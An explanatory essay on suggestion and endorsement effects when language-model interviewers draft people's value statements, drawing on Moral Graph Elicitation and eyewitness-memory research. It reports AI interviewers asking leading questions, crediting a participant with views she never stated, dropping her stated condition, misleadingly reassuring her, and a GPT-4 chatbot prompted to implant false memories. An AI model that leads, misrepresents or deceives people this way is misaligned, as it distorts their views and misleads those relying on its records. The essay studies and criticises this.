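# Suggestion and Endorsement Effects When Language Models Draft People's Value Statements

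## How does a language model come to write a statement of someone's values?

A value statement is a short text that sets out what a person considers important in a particular kind of situation. People usually write their own, if they have one at all. Since 2023, several research groups have instead used a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write them. The model interviews a person, writes a draft, and asks the person to approve or correct it.

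Part of the demand for these statements comes from AI development, where somebody has to decide what a chatbot should aim at. Developers train a chatbot towards some replies and away from others, whether it is answering a girl who is thinking about an abortion or a parent whose son won't do his homework. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that doing whatever the user wants is a poor aim. Their example is a model that faithfully helps a client win votes and, under pressure from rival campaigns, ends up producing propaganda so persuasive that it damages public debate. They would rather train models on values gathered from the public.

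The most obvious way to gather people's values is to ask for them, which is roughly what Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project to set rules for a chatbot with public input, did. Members of the public submitted comments on how the chatbot should behave and voted on one another's. Klingefjord and colleagues point to two comments that won broad support, "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". A developer can't do much with either, and two people who vote for "fun" may mean different things by it. In their experience, people who are asked directly about their values mostly answer with goals, norms, rules or slogans. On abortion, people tend to give a slogan first, which shows which side they are on but gives little help with how to talk to the girl who asked.

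A skilled human interviewer could help people say more about their values than a slogan. The model is meant to do the same work cheaply enough to include hundreds or thousands of participants.

### What counts as a value

The most fully developed method of this kind is Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), which Klingefjord and colleagues created at the Meaning Alignment Institute. It depends on an unusual definition of a value.

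Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for an evening with an old friend might want a place that is open and has the intimacy the friendship calls for. Both criteria guide the choice, but only intimacy belongs to a value, because only intimacy connects the choice to something the person wants to honour or cherish. They then turn this idea into something a chatbot can ask about. They call the criteria a person pays attention to in a choice "attentional policies", and they keep the ones that are constitutive, meaning that the person regards attending to them as part of living well. They define a value as a set of these constitutive policies that a person often uses together in the same kind of choice.

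A values card records a value as a title, a one- or two-sentence summary, and a list of things to attend to. The list makes a card much more specific than a word like "honesty". One card about honesty lists the doubts a speaker has about a claim because of the limits of the methods behind it. Another lists bodily sensations of openness or constriction that show whether the speaker fully stands behind the words. These count as different values, though both people would have told a pollster that they value honesty. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) told his audience to ignore the title and description, which a model generates, and to look at the list. But a model words the list too, which makes this advice less reassuring.

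Hardly anyone would write a list like this unprompted. Klingefjord and colleagues say that people are not used to talking about values as things they attend to. So when a participant approves a text they would never have written alone, MGE is working as designed. This makes the method harder to assess than a transcription service, where any departure from the speaker's words is an error.

### From the question to the card

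Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method in 2023, with funding from OpenAI. They recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, conducted the interviews with special instructions. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

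Each participant first picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another a parent wants to know how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses his homework and spends all his time at the computer. The last asks which weapons the rioters of January 6th used. All are contentious on purpose. The chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply, and went on with follow-up questions of four kinds:

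- **Similar choices.** The chatbot usually began here, by asking what the person pays attention to when choosing by the value they seem to be describing.
- **The good behind a rule.** If the person answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
- **Personal history.** If that led nowhere, it could ask for a story about a time when the person lived by the value, and what they attended to then.
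- **Role models.** If no story came to mind, it could ask about someone the person admires for living by the value, and what that admired person would attend to.

Some kinds of question stay closer to the participant's own conduct than others. A story about a real decision is evidence of what the participant attends to. An answer about a role model describes somebody else, so the resulting card may describe an ideal that the participant respects but does not practice.

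The question about the good behind a rule can also have more than one answer, so someone has to choose a reading. *OpenAI x DFT*, the plain-language report published by the developers at the Meaning Alignment Institute in October 2023, gives the example of a participant who wants the girl to talk to the local religious leader. The report suggests that maybe this participant thinks she should have wise mentors in her life. The participant might instead think that religious leaders have authority over such decisions, which is a different value and leads to different advice. In the interview, the model proposes a reading and the participant has to notice if it is wrong.

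Once the chatbot has a list of things the person attends to, its instructions tell it to check that they matter to the person for their own sake, not just as means to an end. A separate set of instructions then turns the list into a card, which the participant can approve or keep editing until satisfied. In the case study, 97% of participants got as far as a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

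Two details of this step make an approval harder to interpret. First, the chatbot asks about the participant's own choices, but the finished card describes what ChatGPT should do. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for an AI system may differ in some settings, such as therapy. Someone who approves a card may be thinking "this is me" or only "this would be fine for a chatbot". Second, before the participant sees a new card, software compares it with the cards already in the pool, and a model judges whether any of them would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If it finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it fits. Some people therefore approved a text that the model had drafted from a stranger's interview. This does little harm if the matching is good, but approval doesn't prove that a card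 came from the approver's own words.

After the interview, participants judged other people's values. They read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Value B counts as wiser than value A in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it against other things that matter. For instance, participants agreed that a parent who moves from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity has gained wisdom about motivating a child. When most voters agreed that a move made someone wiser, the developers linked the two cards. The resulting moral graph had 85 distinct values and 100 links. The developers then applied PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, to pick the leading values for each context, and they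 hope to train models on these values. An approved card could therefore influence how a chatbot treats people who never took part.

### Drafting for approval elsewhere

Unlike MGE, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) did not interview people about their values. Twenty people texted with a chatbot about their daily lives for a month, and a model then inferred their values from the messages. In a two-hour session, the participants looked at the values it had extracted, read answers it had written in their voice, and heard its reasons. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. But the model's predictions only moderately matched the participants' own answers to a standard 57-item values questionnaire. It overestimated how much people care about self-direction and underestimated how much they care about tradition. The sample was small and a questionnaire is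 an imperfect measure of values, but the result is a reason to distinguish how convincing people find a description of themselves from how accurate it is.

A system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does something similar with political views. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had an AI interviewer talk with people for 45 minutes about their lives and about workplace policies such as the minimum wage. A model then wrote a short biography of each person and estimated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would support a given proposal. People saw their own profile, and the model's estimate stood unless they clicked on "Disagree with prediction?" and corrected their position.

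Sometimes a language model drafts a statement for a whole group. In a project by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and the polling organisation Napolitan Institute, over 2,500 Americans talked about their beliefs and voted on propositions that AI had generated from the conversations. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% felt that the summary represented their opinions.

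Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the largest AI-led interview project so far, uses a style of questioning like MGE's, but its published description includes no comparable approval step. During one week of December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Many began by talking about productivity but named other priorities when Claude asked what they hoped this would make possible. A wish to automate e-mail, for example, became a wish for more time with family. Anthropic treats the later answer as the real one, and Claude sorted the interviews into categories of what people want. The follow-up resembles MGE's question about the good behind a rule, and both rest on the assumption that what people say after a follow-up is nearer to the truth than what they said before it. That may often be correct, but people can also tell from the question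 what sort of answer the interviewer is looking for, and family is an easy answer to give.

### What an approval leaves open

In all of these projects except Anthropic's, a person can accept, or leave unchallenged, a statement they would not have come up with on their own. What does that show about them?

Suppose a father in the MGE study picks the homework question and starts with a rule: no computer until the homework is done. After some follow-ups, the model shows him "Igniting Curiosity", a real card from the case study, and he says yes to it. The card's list includes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest.

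His yes to the card could mean any of three things, and the record doesn't show which. The card may state what he thought all along. He does watch for what interests his son, and he opened with a rule because that is how people answer such questions. The card may instead clarify what he thought. He had never put the value into words, but it already guided his choices, and with the card in front of him he can name evenings when he acted on it. Or the card may replace what he thought. He cared about discipline, the card sounds kinder, and he either comes to believe that curiosity is what matters to him or just approves the card anyway.

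MGE gathers some evidence that could distinguish these cases, since the chatbot may ask about past choices before it drafts anything, but it does not record what the father would have written without help. Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison groups of 300 people each, but those participants worked with short comments such as "AI should be fun", and no group wrote values cards without the chatbot. Clarification is especially hard to separate from replacement because, according to the theory behind MGE, people's values improve as they notice more, so a gap between the opening answer and the card is not a sign of failure. Most participants said afterwards that the process had clarified their thinking, but a father whose view the card had replaced would probably say that too.

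Two influences besides the father's own values could lead him to say yes. A *suggestion effect* is a change in what a person says or thinks they value, caused by content that the interviewer or the draft supplied. An *endorsement effect* is extra agreement that comes from being asked to approve a finished draft, whether or not it fits. The two can occur together or separately. If the father approves the card without much thought but tells a friend that evening that boys need discipline, his values haven't changed and only the approval count is wrong. He might instead reject the card but find himself talking about curiosity a week later, in which case the interview has changed him and the approval count doesn't show it.

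*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the institute that developed MGE and many academic co-authors, observes that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell what users would have reported themselves from model suggestions they simply accept. The paper directs this criticism at methods that store values as free text, with no account of what a value is, and presents MGE's structured cards as an example of the alternative. The structure does help with slogans, which don't fit into a list of things to attend to, but it doesn't show whether the user or the model thought of the items on the list. The paper also leaves open how anyone could reliably tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

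Klingefjord and colleagues argue more convincingly that values of this kind are somewhat harder to fabricate, because a person learns what to attend to only by regularly living by the value. That seems right about someone who has to come up with the list. But the participant in MGE only has to look at a plausible list and recognise it, or think they recognise it.

On an undated page about its interviewing chatbot, the Meaning Alignment Institute writes that the chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds" or finding one that "just sounds good". "Incepting", from the film *Inception*, means planting an idea in someone's mind so that they take it for their own. The institute is right to worry about this, but it does not explain there how the check works or how often it catches anything, and the model that does the checking also asked the questions and wrote the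 card. The 2024 paper describes a check on whether something is merely instrumental, but that does not address this worry, since a value can be important to someone for its own sake and still have come from the chatbot earlier in the conversation. The paper's limitations include model bias, but only in the generated stories, not in the cards.

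## Can an interviewer's questions supply the answer?

The father's card in the homework example could mention curiosity because he brought it up, or because the chatbot did. A question about curiosity could be enough, even if the chatbot never recommended it. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, define a leading question as one whose form or content suggests to the witness which answer the questioner wants. Courts restrict leading questions when lawyers examine their own witnesses.

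### How a question carries content

Many questions take something for granted. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, calls this a presupposition, a condition that has to hold for the question to make sense in its context. For example, asking how fast a car was going when it ran the stop sign presupposes that there was a stop sign. In the father's interview, the chatbot might ask, "What do you notice when you help your son follow his curiosity?" If he answers truthfully with something about the boy's drawings, he also accepts that he helps his son follow his curiosity. To deny that, he would have to dispute the question instead of answering it.

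Changing "a" to "the" in a question can be enough to suggest the answer. In an experiment that Loftus describes, 100 students watched a film of a car accident and then answered questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" or "Did you see the broken headlight?" Students who were asked about "the" object were more likely to say they had seen it, whether or not it had been in the film.

Word choice can also raise or lower an answer. Loftus cites a study in which people guessed a basketball player's height. Their average guess was about 79 inches when asked how tall he was, and about 69 when asked how short. An interviewer can likewise ask the father how firm or how harsh he is about homework, and he will find "firm" easier to admit to.

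A yes-or-no question can supply a complete answer. If the chatbot asks, "Does it matter to you that he enjoys learning?", the father doesn't have to think of anything himself, and he may tend to say yes to questions in general. Hardly any parent would say no to this question. Some other yes-or-no questions are harmless because neither answer sounds better than the other.

Summaries are easier to overlook because the interviewer seems only to be listening. Before asking the next question, an interviewer often repeats back what the person has said, which gives the person a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the father says that his son spends hours building castles in a computer game, and the chatbot replies that the father seems to value nurturing creativity, then asks for an example. He is now busy thinking of an example, and if he doesn't correct the summary, it stays in the conversation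 and the model can use it when it writes the card.

### Cars, barns and headaches

Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and gave them a questionnaire after each. They asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, varying only the verb, with nine students per verb. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The verb made more difference than the actual speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one at 40.

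Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. A student wavering between 30 and 40 might pick the higher number after reading "smashed", with no change in their memory of the film. Or the verb might change the memory itself, making the student recall a worse crash. To test this, they showed 150 students a film of another accident. Fifty then read the speed question with "smashed", fifty read it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked all of them whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group without a speed question. That favours the second explanation, at least for some students, although 34 of the 50 who had read "smashed" still answered correctly.

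Both explanations could also apply to the father. A question about curiosity may influence his answer when he is unsure how to describe himself, or it may change how he remembers the evenings with his son.

"Smashed" exaggerated a collision that did happen, but Loftus later tested presuppositions that were false. In one experiment, she asked half of 150 students how fast a sports car was going when it passed a barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of them said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the students whose question hadn't mentioned it. In another experiment, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Some were then asked whether the leader of the "four" demonstrators was male, and others were asked about the leader of the "twelve". When they gave the number of demonstrators a week later, the first group's average was 6.40 and the second's was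 8.85. Only one in ten students repeated the false number exactly, and the groups still differed without those students. Most people who move towards a suggestion therefore don't copy it, so searching a participant's later answers for the chatbot's exact words would miss much of its influence.

Loftus also compared asking whether something was there with presupposing that it was. After watching a film with no school bus in it, some students were asked whether they had seen a school bus, and others whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. Across five such pairs of questions, 15.6% of the first group and 29.2% of the second reported the missing items a week later, compared with 8.4% of students who had been asked neither kind of question. The difference between 15.6% and 8.4% could have been due to chance, so in this experiment mentioning an item did little, and most of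 the effect came from presupposing it.

Loftus's headache result is the closest of her findings to an interview about values, because it concerns people's reports about themselves. Forty people thought they were taking part in market research. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week, compared with 0.7 for those asked the same question with "occasionally" instead of "frequently". People have far more experience of their own headaches than of any film, yet the averages differed about threefold when one word changed. The study was small and Loftus only summarises it, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

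### Yielding and shifting

Some people are more open to suggestion than others, and the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a test to measure this. According to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, the tester reads out a short story and later asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. Some of the misleading questions offer two false alternatives, while others suggest a plausible detail that is left open in the story. The tester then says that the person has made mistakes and asks all the questions again. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* reports that everyone hears this criticism, however well they did.

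The test gives two main scores. *Yield* counts how many misleading questions the person goes along with in the first round, and *shift* counts how many answers the person changes after the criticism. In an interview about values, letting a wrong summary pass would be a form of yielding, and dropping an objection because the chatbot asks again would be a form of shifting. A polite second request is much milder than being told about mistakes, but it still suggests that the last answer was unsatisfactory.

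Yielding and shifting have partly different causes. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020), in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, had people write down their greatest achievements and then gave them made-up praise. Praise for their memory reduced both tendencies, while praise for being very independent in their judgements reduced only shifting. It seems a person can resist open pressure and still accept a suggestion contained in a question.

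*Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* summarises Gudjonsson's account, in which people give in to suggestion only if they are uncertain, trust the questioner and expect to succeed at answering. All three conditions seem likely in an MGE interview. Few people have listed what they pay attention to when they choose, the chatbot is courteous, and its questions imply that everybody has an answer. People can also resist a suggestion by saying "I don't know", but in MGE a participant who can't answer gets another kind of question. This helps people who need time to find words, but it also makes it hard to leave the interview without a value.

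### Chatbots that question witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, used a chatbot as the questioner in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group of 50 then took a memory test without being questioned. The other three groups of 50 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One group used an online form, another a chatbot that followed a fixed list, and the third a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on their answers. One misleading question asked about a camera in front of the store where the robbers had dropped off their car, though the robbers had come on foot.

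In the memory test, the control group reported an average of 0.54 of the five false details. The average was 1.08 after the form, 1.34 after the fixed-list chatbot and 1.82 (about 36%) after the GPT-4 chatbot. The form and the fixed-list chatbot did not differ significantly, so the chat format probably mattered less than the comments.

Chan and colleagues designed those comments to mislead. They instructed GPT-4 to treat the false answer as correct, to add supporting detail, and to tell people who disagreed that their answer didn't match the evidence. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when one participant wasn't sure whether any did, the chatbot replied that this answer didn't fit the records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a few people had noticed it. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

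A week later, the GPT-4 group still reported an average of 1.84 false details. The control group's average had risen from 0.54 to 1.02 without any misleading questions, so the GPT-4 group went from reporting more than three times as many false details as the control group to less than twice as many.

In the follow-up *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and the summary or chatbot was either honest or misleading. The misleading summary produced more false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more than the summary did. MGE participants get both a conversation and a summary, since the model talks with them and then writes their values card. But the experiment tested only immediate recall, and the material had no particular personal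 relevance to the participants (PsyPost, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*).

In both experiments, researchers set up a chatbot to deceive. MGE's developers set theirs up to find out what people care about, so the size of these effects doesn't apply to MGE. Some of the same behaviour might still occur. In the robbery study, the chatbot repeated an answer in firmer words, praised it and added a detail, all of which a well-intentioned interviewer can also do.

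### A value has no film to check against

In the experiments on witnesses, the researchers know that the film contained no barn, so they can count how many people are wrong. They couldn't count errors this way for the father, because nobody has a record of his values.

In another of Loftus's experiments, the film did contain a stop sign. Of the students whose earlier question had mentioned it, 53% later said they had seen it, compared with 35% of the others. Asking about a barn that wasn't in the film also led more students to remember seeing one, and the two kinds of memory may have felt the same to them. We can tell that the stop-sign question helped students report something real and the barn question misled them only by checking the film. If the father answers a question about curiosity and then remembers evenings when he encouraged his son's interests, the question may have clarified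 a value he already had, or it may have supplied one.

Researchers can still test whether a question's wording influences the answer. The experiment with "smashed" and "hit" would have worked even if nobody had known the cars' speed, because groups of students who watch the same film and are asked the same question should give about the same average estimate. Researchers could likewise randomly assign people to interviews with differently worded questions and compare the resulting cards. A difference would show that the wording mattered, but not which cards were right.

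It isn't clear whether values are easier or harder to influence than memories of a film. The psychologist David Dodd, discussing research such as Loftus's, cites work suggesting that people will probably treat a presupposition as fact if they can't check it. Presuppositions about one's own values are hard to check. On the other hand, a father can compare a suggestion with years of dealings with his son, which should protect him to some extent, whereas someone who watched a stranger's car crash has only a few seconds to draw on. But people also have years of experience with their headaches, and the wording of a question can still influence how they report them.

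### How AI interviewers behave when nobody tells them to mislead

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, studied how an AI interviewer ordinarily behaves. They gave a voice version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a short set of instructions and an outline, had it interview 15 students about their use of AI tools, and classified all 428 of its turns.

The model asked for an example or more detail about what the student had just said in only 4.9% of its turns, and in 27.1% it just acknowledged the answer. Its instructions were to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question contained two or more, and students often answered the first and ignored the rest. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that its acknowledgments were often evaluative, so the students could tell which answers it favored. They treat their percentages as describing only one model version,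 and newer models may well do better.

Too little probing can cause the same problem as leading questions. If the interviewer hasn't drawn out what a person attends to, the model still has to fill the list on the card, so it has to take the missing items from something other than the person's answers.

Zhang and colleagues' scheme has no category for leading questions, so they did not count them. They found that students felt heard when the model paraphrased the content of their answers, but not when it used generic social phrases. This complicates any advice to cut back on summaries, because paraphrasing makes people feel understood but is also where the model can most easily change what they said.

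Fulay and colleagues were more cautious in their interviews about workplace policies. They used a script of predefined questions, partly to limit the agent's own opinions, and let the model add follow-up questions if there was time. MGE's chatbot has to make up most of its questions as it goes, because it needs to find out what lies behind each person's slogan or story.

### One MGE interview, turn by turn

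Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview from their case study. The participant, a Christian woman, had chosen the question from the girl considering an abortion. A model had rated her first message the most ideological response to that question, and the developers present the interview as a success.

The chatbot has eleven turns, each labelled below as *open* if it leaves the answer to her, *summarising* if it restates what she said, or *leading* if it favours a particular answer. Several turns combine a summary with a question, and a few of the labels are debatable.

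In turn 1, the chatbot asks an open question about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply to the girl. The woman answers that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion would be murder.

In turn 2, the chatbot summarises her as valuing life as sacred and believing in acting on "religious teachings". It then asks her, as an open question, for a story about a decision based on these values. She cites the commandment against killing instead of telling a story.

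**Turn 3 (summarising, then leading).** The interviewer asks about a difficult decision that her faith guided, which presupposes that there was one. Her answer contradicts this. She says that she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, although she was already a Christian, because she was in college and more concerned about herself.

**Turn 4 (summarising, then open).** The chatbot comments that she seems to have been "torn" between her situation and her faith, then asks what stands out when she looks back. She had not said she was torn, and her faith had hardly figured in her account. She doesn't correct the comment, and answers that she has matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice.

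In turn 5, the interviewer summarises her as valuing "the process of maturation and reflection". She had described coming round to the right view, which is different from valuing changes of mind in general. The interviewer then asks an open question about what she attends to in such moments, and she gives her most personal answer of the interview. She says she thinks of how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself. She also says she remembers how scared and worried she was, and that she did not fully consider the outcome of her actions.

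In its turn 6 summary, the chatbot tells her that she reflects on "the full outcomes" of her actions when she makes decisions, though she had just admitted that she doesn't. It then asks a leading question about whether these elements "open up new possibilities" and help her towards "the right path". She replies that they will open up new possibilities if she remembers to look to the Bible, and that reading it keeps Christians on the right path. Both phrases came from the chatbot, but she brought in the Bible herself.

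In turn 7, the chatbot first gives a summary that changes the Bible to "religious texts". It then asks leading questions about whether consulting the Bible makes her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She says yes to both, in almost the same words.

Then she sees a card called "Religious Adherence". The table sets each part of it beside the nearest thing she had said.

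| The card | Her answers up to that point |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs | She speaks of God, Jesus and the Bible, and never of religion in general |
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions | The Bible gives guidance for nearly any circumstance, but her faith did not guide the one decision she describes |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | She uses neither word. She names fear and worry, and agrees that the Bible gives her confidence |
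| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | She says that the Bible helps her be more "aligned", after the chatbot has used the word |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She regrets not having considered the outcome of her actions |

The card leaves out much of what she said. It doesn't mention her first point, that life is sacred, or her fear and worry, or that she thinks of how others would feel. These omissions are serious because she had once been in nearly the same position as the girl in the question. A chatbot replying to a scared girl could have used what she remembered, and "feelings of loyalty and blessing" gives it much less guidance.

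The phrase may not come from this interview, since the transcript doesn't show whether she was looking at a matching card from someone else's interview.

**Turn 8 (summarising, then open).** The chatbot explains the card and asks whether it accurately reflects what she values and, if not, what she would change. She answers "Yes exactly", but only as long as the person is a Christian. She explains that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate her own.

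This is a request for an easy change. The chatbot could have replaced "religious" with "Christian" and shown her the card again.

Turn 9 is leading. The interviewer tells her that the card is specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users, then asks whether, given that, she would be satisfied with the card as it is. She says no and repeats that she can't encourage anyone to follow a false god. The reassurance is misleading, because MGE collects values to shape how a model treats everybody, and by Klingefjord and colleagues' account her value went into the moral graph. Her worry about what ChatGPT would tell people of other religions was therefore relevant.

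In turn 10, the chatbot narrows its question further in a leading way, asking whether the card reflects the values she would want ChatGPT to consider in her own conversations only. She replies, "Yes but only with fellow Christians".

**Turn 11 (neither).** It thanks her for submitting her value. No revised card appears in the transcript.

By this count, five of the ten turns that ask her for something are open and five are leading. Four of the leading turns come from turn 6 onwards, when the card is about to appear or already on the screen. Three summaries credit her with something she hadn't said. She keeps to her condition in all three replies about the card, so she does not give way under pressure in the sense measured by Gudjonsson's shift score. But the chatbot changes the question until her answer begins with "yes", and the card has no place for the rest of her answer.

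Klingefjord and colleagues read the interview differently. They think the chatbot got from a slogan to what the woman pays attention to, and that the card is substantially less ideological than her first message. They are right that the interview got beyond the slogan, because no survey comment would have brought out the story of the pregnancy scare. But little of that story reached the card, and the card is less ideological partly because it omits her conviction that only Christianity is true, which she tried three times to put back. The card that other participants' votes placed above hers, "Faith-anchored personal growth", moves further in this direction, towards each person's own conscience and relationship with their faith.

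This transcript shows that an MGE interview could end with items on the card that the participant hadn't mentioned, and that the chatbot could accept a conditional yes without adding the condition, but one transcript can't show how often either happens. It may be a worse case than most, since the developers picked it for its extreme opening, and a participant who starts with slogans gives the model less to work with. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. To find out how common the problem is, someone would have to trace each card item to the participant's own words across many transcripts.

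The transcript also doesn't show that the card was wrong about her. She may well feel loyalty and blessing when she follows the Bible, and may have been glad to see it put that way. She objected where her church's teaching left her in no doubt, but said nothing about the feelings. Perhaps she recognised them, or was too concerned about the Muslims and Buddhists to give that line much thought.

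## Why might people agree with a draft that does not fit them?

The chatbot has shown the father from the homework example a card titled "Igniting Curiosity," and he has to say whether it reflects what he values. He might say yes even if it doesn't, or only partly does. He might be tired and read little more than the title. He might read every line and not want to be difficult. He might see himself in the card because almost any parent would. Or he might notice that one line is wrong and decide that explaining it isn't worth the trouble.

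People can agree with a draft that does not fit them for different reasons, but their agreement looks the same in each case. More time would help a father who skims the draft, but not one who has read a pleasant description carefully and sincerely believes it is about him.

### Yes as the easy answer

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree or answer yes regardless of a question's content, has troubled survey researchers for over sixty years. They have three main explanations for it. Some people may be agreeable by temperament, some may defer to an interviewer who seems to have higher status, and some may say yes when they don't know what to answer.

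Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, proposed that survey respondents often satisfice, or choose a merely satisfactory answer, when finding the best one would take a lot of thought or motivation. To answer well, people have to search their memory and weigh what they find. Those who satisfice do this hastily or not at all, then take a shortcut, such as agreeing with whatever the question asserts or favouring the status quo.

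Checking a values card properly is hard work. The father would have to recall several evenings with his son and ask, for each line on the list, whether he really attends to it and whether it matters to him for its own sake. The median MGE participant spent 15 minutes on the whole process, including the interview and three stories about other people's values.

Researchers can measure acquiescence by asking for the same opinion in two opposite ways. Hill and Roberts put 53 questions to thousands of people in the United States and China for a 2023 paper, which they later corrected (Hill and Roberts, 2025). For each question, each person saw at random either a statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its denial. If people responded only to the content, as many would reject the denial as accept the statement. On 52 of the 53, more people accepted the statement than rejected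 its denial.

Some of the gaps were large. One statement was that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new e-mails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. Of the people who saw this statement, 64% agreed with it, but only 22% of those who saw its denial rejected the denial. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions didn't eliminate the problem.

Most of the questions were about facts and rumours, but a few were about norms, which are closer to values. When the statement was that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, 80% agreed. When it was that candidates need not accept the outcome, only 52% disagreed. Support for being "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly was 24% with one wording and 12% with the other. The statements in each pair aren't perfect opposites, so acquiescence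 may not explain the whole difference.

Careless and dishonest respondents probably inflated the gaps too. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports an August 2025 repeat of the American experiment, with 2,193 people from the original survey marketplace and 3,036 from a panel with better quality control. The average gap was about 12 percentage points in the marketplace and 5 in the panel.

In the original data, a survey company had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, which made educated people look less prone to acquiescence. With those 14 removed, people with postgraduate degrees looked the most prone to it, which contradicted decades of research and prompted the repeat. In the better panel, education made no difference. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* attributes the contradictory result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and warns that attention checks don't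 catch all of them.

For MGE, the 5-point figure is probably a better guide than the 12-point one, because its participants had to hold a conversation before they saw a card, which someone clicking at random would struggle to do. A bias of 5 points would hardly matter if nearly everybody approves a card for good reasons. But the figure comes from short statements about public affairs, and acquiescence seems to depend on how much people know about the topic. In the better panel, the wording made no significant difference to answers about the 2024 rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, which most people had heard. The father knows his son well, but nobody has ever asked him what he attends to when the boy won't do his homework, so it's hard to say whether the card covers a familiar topic for him.

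A survey designer might try to avoid the problem by dropping yes-or-no questions. The chatbot could ask the father how much curiosity matters, with an answer for each level, instead of asking whether he agrees that it matters. He could then no longer simply say yes, though people can still favour the positive end of a scale. Hill and Roberts tried a multiple-choice format in their surveys and found no evidence that it worked better.

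### Pleasing the interviewer

A demand effect is a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researcher wants. Here, the father may guess that he is expected to approve the card, because the chatbot has thanked him for every answer, produced a card that seems to have taken some work, and asked whether he is happy with it.

Experiments have mostly found that participants change their answers to help researchers less than one might fear. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five earlier survey experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers were trying to show. If people wanted to help, those who knew the purpose should have produced larger effects, but they didn't. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects.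 A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

Inattention could also explain the small effects. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Mummolo and Peterson's result alongside an argument by Sood, who has studied the quality of answers from paid online workers. Sood argues that participants don't act on the researcher's purpose because they aren't paying attention to it. If he is right, an approval step would be less reliable, since someone who ignores a sentence about a study's purpose may also ignore a line on a card.

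Even if participants do pay attention, I would expect demand to matter more for a values card than in those experiments.

In a typical survey experiment, each participant sees one version of a text, and the hypothesis is about the difference between versions. To help the researcher, a participant would have to work out which version they got and shift their answer in the direction the researcher expects. For the father, the helpful answer is plainly yes. De Quidt and colleagues' reassurance also depends on good design. An obvious precaution would be to have someone other than the drafter ask whether the draft is right, but in MGE the same chatbot conducts the interview, presents the card and asks for approval.

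On the other hand, a chatbot has no feelings to hurt, and Yun and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people feel less need to impress one than a human interviewer. People can also be blunt with a chatbot. The woman in the abortion interview told it "No" when it asked her to be satisfied with the card as it was.

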